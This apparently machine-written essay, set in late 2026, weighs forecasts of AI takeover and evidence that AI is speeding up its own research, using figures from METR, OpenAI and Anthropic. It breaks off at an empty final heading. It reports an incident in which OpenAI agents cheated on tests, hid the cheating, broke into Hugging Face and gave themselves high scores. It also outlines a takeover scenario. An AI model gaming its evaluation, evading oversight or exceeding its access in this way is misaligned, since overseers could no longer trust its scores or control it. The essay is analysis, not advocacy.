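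Hinton offered no separate evidence for Christiano's 18-month figure, so a politician who has heard it from both men has heard only one forecast.

### Christiano's Toronto lectures

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards highly rated ones. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He gave the Hinton Lectures from 9 to 11 November, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI.

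The first lecture explained why an AI might try to take over. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, and cheating is sometimes the easiest way to get one. Developers can penalise the cheating they catch, but some models respond by hiding it better. Christiano's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents found that cheating was the fastest way through a test and realised that they would lose marks if caught. They broke into Hugging Face to learn more about how OpenAI evaluated them. In less than a week they controlled parts of OpenAI's own systems and were giving themselves high scores, according to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026).

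He then asked what would happen if the AI systems of 2028 failed in the same way. More capable agents might see people as the main obstacle to a high score. They might take over a company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, until nobody could reverse the process. The July agents stopped well short of this. Rob Wiblin notes in his summary of Christiano's lectures that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim to take over completely.

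Zvi Mowshowitz shares many of Christiano's worries but expects many people to doubt the snowballing step. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he lists several ways the snowballing could stop early. An AI that has secured its reward might not want anything more, it might decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice while they could still undo the damage. Christiano's argument requires only a reasonable chance that none of these happens, but we can't estimate that chance from one incident.

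In his second lecture, Christiano used trends to assess whether an AI that tried to take over could succeed. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has a benchmark of jobs that take a freelancer about ten hours. A year earlier, AI systems had done under 2% of them acceptably, and Christiano said the figure was now about 40%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

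That jump doesn't by itself show that progress is accelerating. On the S-shaped curve that forecasters fit to benchmark scores, a given gain in ability changes the score far more in the middle of the range than near 0% or 100%. If s is the share of jobs done acceptably, a model's position on the curve is

ln(s / (1 − s))

The rise from 2% to 40% is about 3.5 units on this scale, and another 3.5 units would bring the score to about 96%. Steady progress could therefore produce another large increase in the score over the next year.

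Christiano also extrapolated from progress since 2018 to the next four years. By the end of that period, he said, the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "really no evidence" of a slowdown within those four years, although he accepts that one must come eventually.

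Christiano used mathematics as an example of how abruptly a field can change. In October 2026, according to thezvi's *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, with an average budget of three hours of heavy computing per problem. OpenAI cautioned that results without machine-checked proofs might contain errors. Christiano argued that mathematics had advanced more that month than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power, but said companies were also investing far more in automating it. The dependence on computing power matters because checking a formal proof takes little of it, while researchers often have to train an expensive model to find out whether a new method works. Christiano's estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration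 rose from 50% in September to about two-thirds in November, based on data in which he had low confidence.

In the first lecture he said that there was "meaningful risk" of a takeover within 6 to 12 months. A few days later, he put a number on it. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers went full speed ahead. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that at full speed

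P(takeover, given superintelligence) > 0.10 / 0.33 ≈ 30%

Someone who accepts his one-in-three estimate but puts this second probability at 3% gets a total risk of 1%. The benchmarks and the mathematics are relevant to the first probability, but the second depends mostly on the argument about cheating and on a single incident.

His estimates have also changed quickly. In September he gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, and called both figures personal judgments. If he meant the same event in November, his one-year estimate more than doubled in two months. He attributes the change to AI's results in mathematics and computer science, and to METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The second reason is weaker than it looked, because OpenAI has since published more detailed data that, according to Mother Jones,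 shows only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress.

Press reports often made the lectures sound more certain or more specific than they were. El Diario de Sonora applied the coin flip to "the next few years" and dropped the condition that developers take the fastest path. Antena 3 reported a warning that many people would most likely die in an AI accident in the near future. Christiano had said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. He gave no date, and the most likely cause of death can still have a probability far below one half. Channel 24's *Член совета директоров OpenAI заявляет, что уже через год мы можем оказаться* (2026) attributed to him a figure of about 20% within a year, but for a broader event in which misaligned AI prevents people from living normally.

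The 18-month figure has a similar history. In October, Christiano spoke of a "real chance" that within 6 to 18 months humanity would struggle to prevail against AI systems "if they wanted to escape human control", as quoted in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. This is a forecast of what AI systems could do if they wanted to escape. BetaKit reports that in the second lecture he used the same range for the risk of takeover itself. Hinton's "this stuff might happen" could refer to either the capability or the takeover.

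### The September 2026 joint paper

Six weeks before the lectures, Hinton had put his name to a more cautious document, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its more than 20 authors include Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. All wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

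Much of their evidence comes from AI companies. Besides the rise in AI-written code at Anthropic, they cite a rise in the share of the company's research and development that AI did with only light supervision, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

The rest of the case is theoretical. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. Chan and colleagues think a company that could automate their work could run enough copies of an AI researcher to add the equivalent of millions more people. The copies would help build better successors, and the workforce would grow again. Chan and colleagues conclude from "preliminary evidence" that this feedback could set off an intelligence explosion. They warn that people might then lose control of the resulting systems, and that one company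 or country could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

The scientists hedge nearly every step of their argument. They consider an intelligence explosion far from certain, and *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists what they think could prevent it, including too little computing power, research tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs. They come closest to giving a date with "some tentative extrapolations" that have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. Olson's summary gives no probability for an explosion.

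The paper's cautious wording probably helped it attract so many signatories. Clark, for example, has written that the world is in the early stages of the singularity, which Clark defines as a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. Someone who expects an explosion much later could still agree that one is possible and that governments should prepare for it. Campaigners who cite the paper alongside Christiano's one-in-three estimate for the coming year imply that its 20 signatories support a forecast the paper doesn't contain.

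Chan and colleagues ask governments to do three things. The first is to find out how much of AI research has been automated, by placing auditors inside the companies and requiring reports on the pace of progress. The second is to develop ways of slowing an explosion in AI capabilities, such as a speed limit on their growth, secure and isolated facilities for AI research, and verifiable international agreements. The third is to prepare society with emergency plans for cyberattacks, sudden job losses and a loss of control. The first request is the easiest to defend while the evidence is uncertain, because the audits would show whether progress is accelerating.

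Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further in November, writing that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what humanity does over the next year will have great consequences, according to Common Dreams. He appeared to be reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim, not yet verified, to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model. Wang stated no probability, and his only time frame was for human decisions, not for the arrival of superintelligence. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang also did not promise that Meta would slow down.

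### What the sceptics argue

LeCun has the most general objection. In September 2026, Alliancy, a French business publication, reported that he considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks an intelligent system has to learn how the physical world behaves and use that knowledge to plan, and that text contains too little information about that world.

He has also argued since at least 2023 that errors accumulate in systems that write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

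(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. Results in mathematics have badly weakened this argument, since models now solve hard problems by reasoning at great length. They can often notice and correct their mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for.

LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, an AI researcher sceptical of short timelines, expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. If robots can't already do that, LeCun has a case. But this is evidence against a takeover within a year only if the AI would need robots, and Christiano's scenario begins with hacking and human allies. LeCun's claim about a "viable path" is also as hard to check as Hinton's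 18 months, because it has no date and developers now add so much reinforcement learning and outside software to their models that LeCun could attribute any success to those additions.

Gary Marcus's complaint that AI is unreliable still has merit, since AI systems do unacceptable work on about 60% of the ten-hour freelance jobs. In September 2026, Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. According to Antena 3, he accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but he sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out.

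AI's unreliability protects people from some dangers much more than from others. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt works 40% of the time and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. A secret takeover needs every step to work. If it takes twenty independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is only 12%. This supports Marcus in taking cyberattacks seriously while doubting extinction, as long as people notice and respond to failed steps.

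Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, said in an interview with Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He argued that models lacked several abilities that an employee has: they couldn't keep learning from what people told them, were weak outside text, and couldn't operate a computer well enough. The last claim has become the most outdated, as the OSWorld result at the end of 2025 showed. Karpathy has also changed his mind about coding. He wrote in February 2026 that coding agents had only started to work in December 2025.

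The sceptics' best argument is still that the models don't keep learning. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that their lack of "basic learning capabilities" limits their productivity, and says it is therefore naive to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. He still expects superintelligence by 2030. These views are compatible if AI can speed up AI research without being able to keep learning, and the October results show that it can at least do mathematics without that ability.

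Other sceptics accept more of the warning than these three. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton argued in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the public misreads benchmark gains as a sign that AI is about to take everyone's job. Factors beyond capability decide whether people can use a system in practice, and he thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But he accepts that a break in the trend, for example from recursive self-improvement, would change his analysis. In *toby ord on where agi timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord thinks transformative AI is probably a decade away and argues for a wide range of possible dates. He considers AI self-improvement uniquely dangerous but thinks it might not work.

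Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both said the difference was not huge and that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

### The statements side by side

| Speaker and date | Claim | Time frame | Stated probability | Kind of evidence | Source |
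|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | AI becomes smarter than people | 5 to 20 years | None | Theoretical argument | His Twitter post |
| Hinton, December 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years | 10–20% | Theoretical argument and analogy | Magyar Nemzet |
| Hinton, early November 2026 | An AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl | By the end of 2027 | None ("may") | Analogy | 444 |
| Hinton, 11 November 2026 | AI becomes smarter than people | 10 years, or 18 months following Christiano | None ("might") | Another scientist's forecast | Freedom Bunker |
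| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | 4%; 15% | Trends and theoretical argument | Infobae |
| Christiano, 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Trends, private company data, theoretical argument | Patel |
| Christiano, 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence, if development does not slow | 1 year | About one in three | Trends and private company data | Patel |
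| Bengio, Pachocki, Hinton, Clark and others, September 2026 | Automated AI research could compress years of progress into months | No firm date | None | Company data, trends, theoretical argument | Chan and colleagues |
| Wang, November 2026 | "Superintelligence is arriving" | No date | None | None stated | Common Dreams |
| LeCun, September 2026 | Language models won't lead to human-level intelligence | None | None | Theoretical argument | Alliancy |
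| Marcus, reported November 2026 | No credible scenario for human extinction | Near term | None | Judgment of current systems | Antena 3 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI is about a decade away | 10 years | None | Experience with current systems | Interview with Patel |

Only Hinton and Christiano give probabilities, and theirs are personal judgments. The sceptics in the table give none, so nobody will be able to score their predictions more precisely than Wang's.

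### How much should a scientist's standing count?

Building AI systems and forecasting them are different skills. Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists is a familiar example, and specialists were no more accurate overall than superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament. Expertise also covers only part of a forecast. Christiano knows as much as anyone about how training on human ratings can go wrong, which is directly relevant to predicting whether a model will cheat. But predicting whether AI systems could overthrow a government also requires knowledge of armies, police forces and power grids, which neither he nor Hinton has spent a career studying.

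Wiblin, an admirer, calls Christiano one of the most calibrated people he has met, but Christiano's account of his own record is more useful. Christiano told Patel that his most obvious error had been expecting slower progress than occurred. He also doesn't seem to oversell his own work, since he puts the chance that the Alignment Research Center, which he founded, will succeed at closer to 10% than 50%.

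People inside AI companies see unreleased models and internal data, but this has not always made their forecasts accurate. In November 2025, OpenAI said it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones by 2028 and beyond, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns of catastrophic risk amid exponential AI development*. If even part of the October mathematics holds up, that forecast was much too cautious. Amodei, by contrast, overestimated progress when he forecast that AI would write 90% of code within months. By September 2026, OpenAI was predicting that AI would be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, while Christiano's estimate ranged from several months to several years, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*.

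*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The staff may know something that the academics don't. But people who expect an explosion are also more likely to join such a company, and colleagues who share that view may reinforce it. Publishing the companies' internal data would help show which explanation is right. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important evidence from their public report, saying that publishing it would help competitors.

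Nearly everyone in the dispute has something to gain from being believed. Wang, Pachocki and Clark work for companies that profit if investors think their technology will soon become immensely powerful. Some safety organisations raise money more easily when people are alarmed. Gizmodo made this point when discussing Christiano's warnings, but thought it cynical to explain them by that motive alone. LeCun founded a start-up, AMI Labs, on the premise that language models are a dead end, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising them. METR takes no money from AI companies, Mother Jones reports, but one co-author of the Anthropic study received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it.

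These interests are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show that anyone is wrong. A statement deserves somewhat more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest. On joining OpenAI's board, Christiano said that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (quoted in Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). Pachocki put his name to a paper that proposes embedded auditors and a speed limit for companies like his own. Wang's warning did not go against Meta's interest.

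Like the timeline forecasters, some of these scientists rely on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. Christiano, who persuaded Hinton, had raised his own estimate partly because of METR's report, which is based on one company's data. He is also married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and has issued similar warnings. Mother Jones found that even the people most worried about AI takeover commonly think the danger is more likely a few years away than a few months.

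## Is AI already speeding up its own development, and what would follow?

Forecasters' views on whether the danger is a few months or a few years away depend mostly on what they expect from a feedback loop. AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and look for errors. If this lets researchers find better training methods sooner, the next model will be more capable and help them more. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and it could become an intelligence explosion if each round gives a bigger boost than the one before.

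The shortest forecasts depend on AI speeding up its own development, because steady progress would be too slow. A company moving at twice the old pace would make two years of ordinary progress each year, which is fast but not explosive. To reach superintelligence within a year, the pace would probably have to keep rising. Diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, two of the limits that Chan and colleagues list, work against that acceleration.

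Until late 2026, outsiders had little data on whether AI was speeding up its own development. That November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic, and OpenAI published figures about itself.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 key employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and data on training compute and the efficiency of training methods, according to the extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

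Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's comparison that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

METR also made a broader, less certain judgment. Most of the staff on the project thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

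AI development can speed up for reasons other than the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic's use of AI in research probably accounts for most of the acceleration today, but that other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Anthropic's employees said that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own. METR saw no bottleneck in data, compute or methods that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detail.

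Outsiders can check very little of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's roughly 100-page report. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal, according to a German reprint of the public text, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check, but said a roadmap for going faster would worsen the risks METR worries about.

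That worry is reasonable, but Anthropic's public account was misleading in the other direction. METR compared the risk report the company published in August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The 1.9 figure also depends on models that the public can't use, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. That made it hard to argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old pace, as the released models alone could suggest. However, Epoch AI has warned that measuring more models can make progress look faster if researchers plot only the record-setting ones. Epoch's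 own results held up when it corrected for this, but it did so in April, before these models existed.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), which follows a first edition in September, estimates how often coding agents finish research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

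The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
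| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

METR's time-horizon curve can be used to convert OpenAI's success rates into time horizons, which can be compared with the trends that forecasters extrapolate. If a typical task takes 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one, the curve through both success rates gives a 50% time horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. OpenAI's agents improved most on the longer tasks but remained unreliable on the shorter ones, so the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

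This would explain how OpenAI can report rapid gains while Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, sees little progress in the same data. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI at about 16 minutes. He puts it at about nine minutes at Google. The horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer. My two-point fit is rough, especially for tasks so much shorter than the ones it uses, and it may agree with Naam's figure partly by luck. But the difference between 50% and 80% success matters a lot for the feedback loop, because someone has to find and fix the failures.

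OpenAI's success rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate, and this bias could raise or lower the rates. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will give them more suitable tasks, while those who come to trust agents may give them harder ones.

People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One had an idea that only started to work well after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited only people.

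### Why Anthropic seems to have sped up more

On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is an increase of 17%, whereas METR found a near-doubling at Anthropic.

Much of the gap may come from where each company started. Suppose one company speeds up from 8 points a year to 15, while its rival goes from 14 to 16. The first has accelerated by a factor of 1.9 and the second by only 1.1, but the second is still improving faster. METR lists an unusually low growth rate at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 as one reason its estimate could be too high. Naam thinks much of the acceleration visible in Anthropic's released models was the company catching up with the frontier.

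The two comparisons also differ in the indexes they use. METR compared Anthropic's recent scores with its earlier ones on a single index. OpenAI compared a growth rate from its own index with one from Epoch's, and it acknowledges that its models score higher on its own version. Part of the 17% could therefore be due to the difference between the indexes.

OpenAI may also have actually accelerated less. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that the company paused some reinforcement learning to strengthen security after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

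Another series from OpenAI, which tracks its base models' prediction loss on text they had not trained on, suggests a sharper acceleration. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored similarly despite coming out almost three years apart, but GPT-6.2 improved greatly on GPT-5.2, and an unreleased model improved further. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text. The series also leaves out reinforcement learning, which produced most of OpenAI's progress before GPT-5.3. A company that shifts effort from reinforcement learning to pretraining could show a sudden large improvement in this series without progressing much faster overall.

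The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is fairly strong, but it is much weaker for the claim that frontier AI development as a whole is moving twice as fast. A forecast for the industry therefore shouldn't start from Anthropic's figure alone.

### Can researchers judge their own speed?

Anthropic employees who use its most capable internal model say it makes them about 12 times as productive, on average. A few months earlier, they estimated half that for Claude Mythos 5. The numbers come from informal Slack polls and interviews, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

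METR has good reason to be wary of such claims. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source software they knew well. Each listed real tasks, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that the programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

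Those programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. METR's later study, the one Kokotajlo used as a floor, found that AI sped up programmers who returned from the first trial by 18% and new recruits by 4%. The later study gives little evidence of how much AI helps now, but the first trial still shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed.

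If Anthropic's employees overestimate AI's help by a factor of about 1.5, as those programmers did, their estimate of 12 falls to 8, which is still a huge effect. But nobody has measured whether people who manage a dozen agents at once have the same bias.

A larger problem is that "productive" can refer to speed or to the value of the work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. For example, an agent might take five minutes to make a chart that would have taken a researcher two hours by hand. That is a 24-fold speed-up, but the chart adds little value if the researcher wouldn't otherwise have bothered to make it.

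Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines productivity gains more strictly. By its definition, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI assistance if its technical staff could do everything four times as fast, including thinking and holding meetings. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely with the models available at the time.

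In a similar survey, OpenAI asked 101 of its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer to one question was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. That is much closer to the result of METR's survey than to those of the Slack polls. OpenAI's figure comes from another company and a hypothetical question, but asking about trade-offs at least makes people think about value.

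Estimates based on output don't rely on opinion, but they require other assumptions. Thomas Kwa of METR started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. All of the several standard economic models he tried implied that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

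Before the November assessment, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey was small, used coarse questions and provided little evidence about the level of risk. The November assessment seems to give interviews and surveys about the right weight by treating them as consistent with a doubled pace while noting that they are hard to interpret.

### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

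Ajeya Cotra of METR took no part in the Anthropic project and did not see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (6 November 2026), she argued that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

She begins with two sources of better AI, more training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to supply all of the extra progress. If methods used to contribute half of each year's progress, doubling the total means their contribution must rise from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old yearly total, a threefold increase. If they used to contribute two-thirds, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

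Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

speed of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, making discoveries three times as fast requires nine times the labour. Because she is uncertain how much of the acceleration comes from AI, she uses a range of two to three times the speed, which requires four to nine times the labour. The requirement then rises because the remaining discoveries are harder after several months of fast progress. Her final estimate is about 10 times the labour, though she says it could be substantially higher or lower.

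Cotra notes how well this matches the employees' own figure of 12. But her answer depends heavily on the exponent for labour. If it were 0.7 rather than 0.5, a threefold increase in discovery would need only about 4.8 times the labour, and at 0.3 it would need 39 times. Her calculation is also uncertain, and neither it nor the poll of employees is strong enough to confirm the other.

She then argues that the effect could compound, because models will speed up researchers further as they improve. An extrapolation she calls "naive" reaches superintelligence within a year.

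### A toy model of the feedback loop

A simple equation shows what has to be true for that extrapolation to work. This is a toy model for illustration, which neither Cotra nor METR has endorsed. Let x be the progress made from now on, measured in old-pace years. One old-pace year is the amount of progress that used to take a calendar year. With t in calendar years,

dx/dt = 2gˣ

The 2 means that today's pace is double the old one. Each year's worth of progress at the old pace multiplies research speed by g, after accounting for diminishing returns. If g is 1.2, that much progress makes research 20% faster.

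If g is greater than 1, the solution grows without limit and reaches infinity after

1 / (2 ln g) years

With g at 2, the first year's worth of progress at the old pace takes 4.3 months, the second takes 2.2, the third takes 1.1, and the whole infinite series takes less than nine months. Real progress can't become infinite, so something outside the model, such as the supply of chips, must have slowed it by then.

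| g | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 | Growth runs away after 0.7 years |
| 1.65 | Growth runs away after 1 year |
| 1.2 | Growth runs away after 2.7 years |
| 1 | Progress stays at twice the old pace |
| 0.8 | Progress slows, and is back to the old pace after 2.2 years |

If a runaway feedback loop is used as a proxy for superintelligence, Cotra's extrapolation requires g to be at least 1.65. Someone who believes in the same loop but thinks g is 1.2 would expect governments to have almost three years instead of one.

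Which is right is unclear from METR's published figures. METR puts the average pace over the past year at 1.9 and the pace by October 2026 at about 2, though the latter might be 1.3 or 3. If it was 2, the pace had hardly risen since the initial jump in late 2025. In the toy model, that implies a g of 1.055 and growth that runs away only after about nine years. If it was 3, the pace had more than doubled during the year, which implies a g of about 1.6 and runaway growth in about nine months. If it was 1.3, Anthropic was already slowing down.

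This calculation assumes that only the loop changed the pace, which METR doesn't believe. Other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025, and AI contributed more later. If the other causes faded while AI's help grew, the total could have stayed steady even as the loop strengthened. METR also mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, and says giving them too little weight would make its estimate too low. These are reasons to think g is above 1.055, but they don't justify a value as high as 1.65.

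### Diminishing returns, compute and cost

Before METR's assessment, economists and sceptics had tried to estimate the strength of the loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026), by Cheryl Wu, Tom Cunningham and others, breaks the loop into links and gives each an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The loop's strength depends on the product of these elasticities.

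For example, suppose a 1% improvement in AI adds 1.5% to useful research labour, and 1% more labour adds 0.5% to the next improvement. The product is 0.75, so the first 1% leads to another 0.75%, then 0.56%, and so on. The total approaches 4%, a large but limited boost. If the product were above 1, each improvement would be larger than the one before. Wu and co-authors estimate, in a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

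Naam gave a more definite answer in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that the loop of AI speeding up its own development would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He also warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same. If AI has since accounted for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of development, the loop there is probably stronger than he thought, but a loop that eventually weakens could still double the pace.

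According to Naam, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that faster growth in spending and other inputs, rather than AI, appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this objection, since a company can also spend more on experiments, data, staff and the agents themselves.

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Another year of growth at that monthly rate would raise the figure more than 300-fold, to nearly $800,000 a day. OpenAI pays less than list price, and prices fall, but no company could sustain that growth. Part of the recent speed-up may therefore come from rapid growth in the hours of AI labour used, which can't continue at the same rate. Between May and October, agent time per researcher grew elevenfold. Nothing in OpenAI's index suggests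 that progress grew nearly that much, although the effects may take months to reach finished models.

Garicano has also made a more general argument about weak links, in Mounk's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. AI might invent any number of cancer drugs, but they would still have to go through years of clinical trials. AI research has its own slow steps, such as waiting for a large training run to finish. If a share w of the work stays at its old speed, then no matter how fast the rest becomes, the whole can't speed up by more than

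1 / w

A researcher could become 12 times as productive only if no more than a twelfth of the work stayed at the old speed. That is hard to reconcile with agents that complete 25% of one kind of coding task and 79% of another. However, researchers can work around a slow step by running several projects at once or choosing projects that avoid it.

OpenAI expects that hard-to-automate tasks will take up more of its researchers' time, and that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. It doesn't claim to have shown that science is moving faster, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more code and more experiments do not establish that.

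The usual reply is Christiano's comparison with mathematics, where sceptics could also have listed plausible bottlenecks before October. But testing a training method costs far more than checking a proof, so the comparison holds only if AI gets much better at choosing which experiments to run. OpenAI's researchers say their agents are still weak at this, though one had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long.

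Economists can doubt that AI will cause explosive economic growth and still accept that its capabilities are growing explosively. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, write that the capabilities explosion is already happening. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. AI systems could break into computer networks long before they transform the economy, so this growth forecast should not reassure officials who worry about such attacks.

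### How forecasters responded

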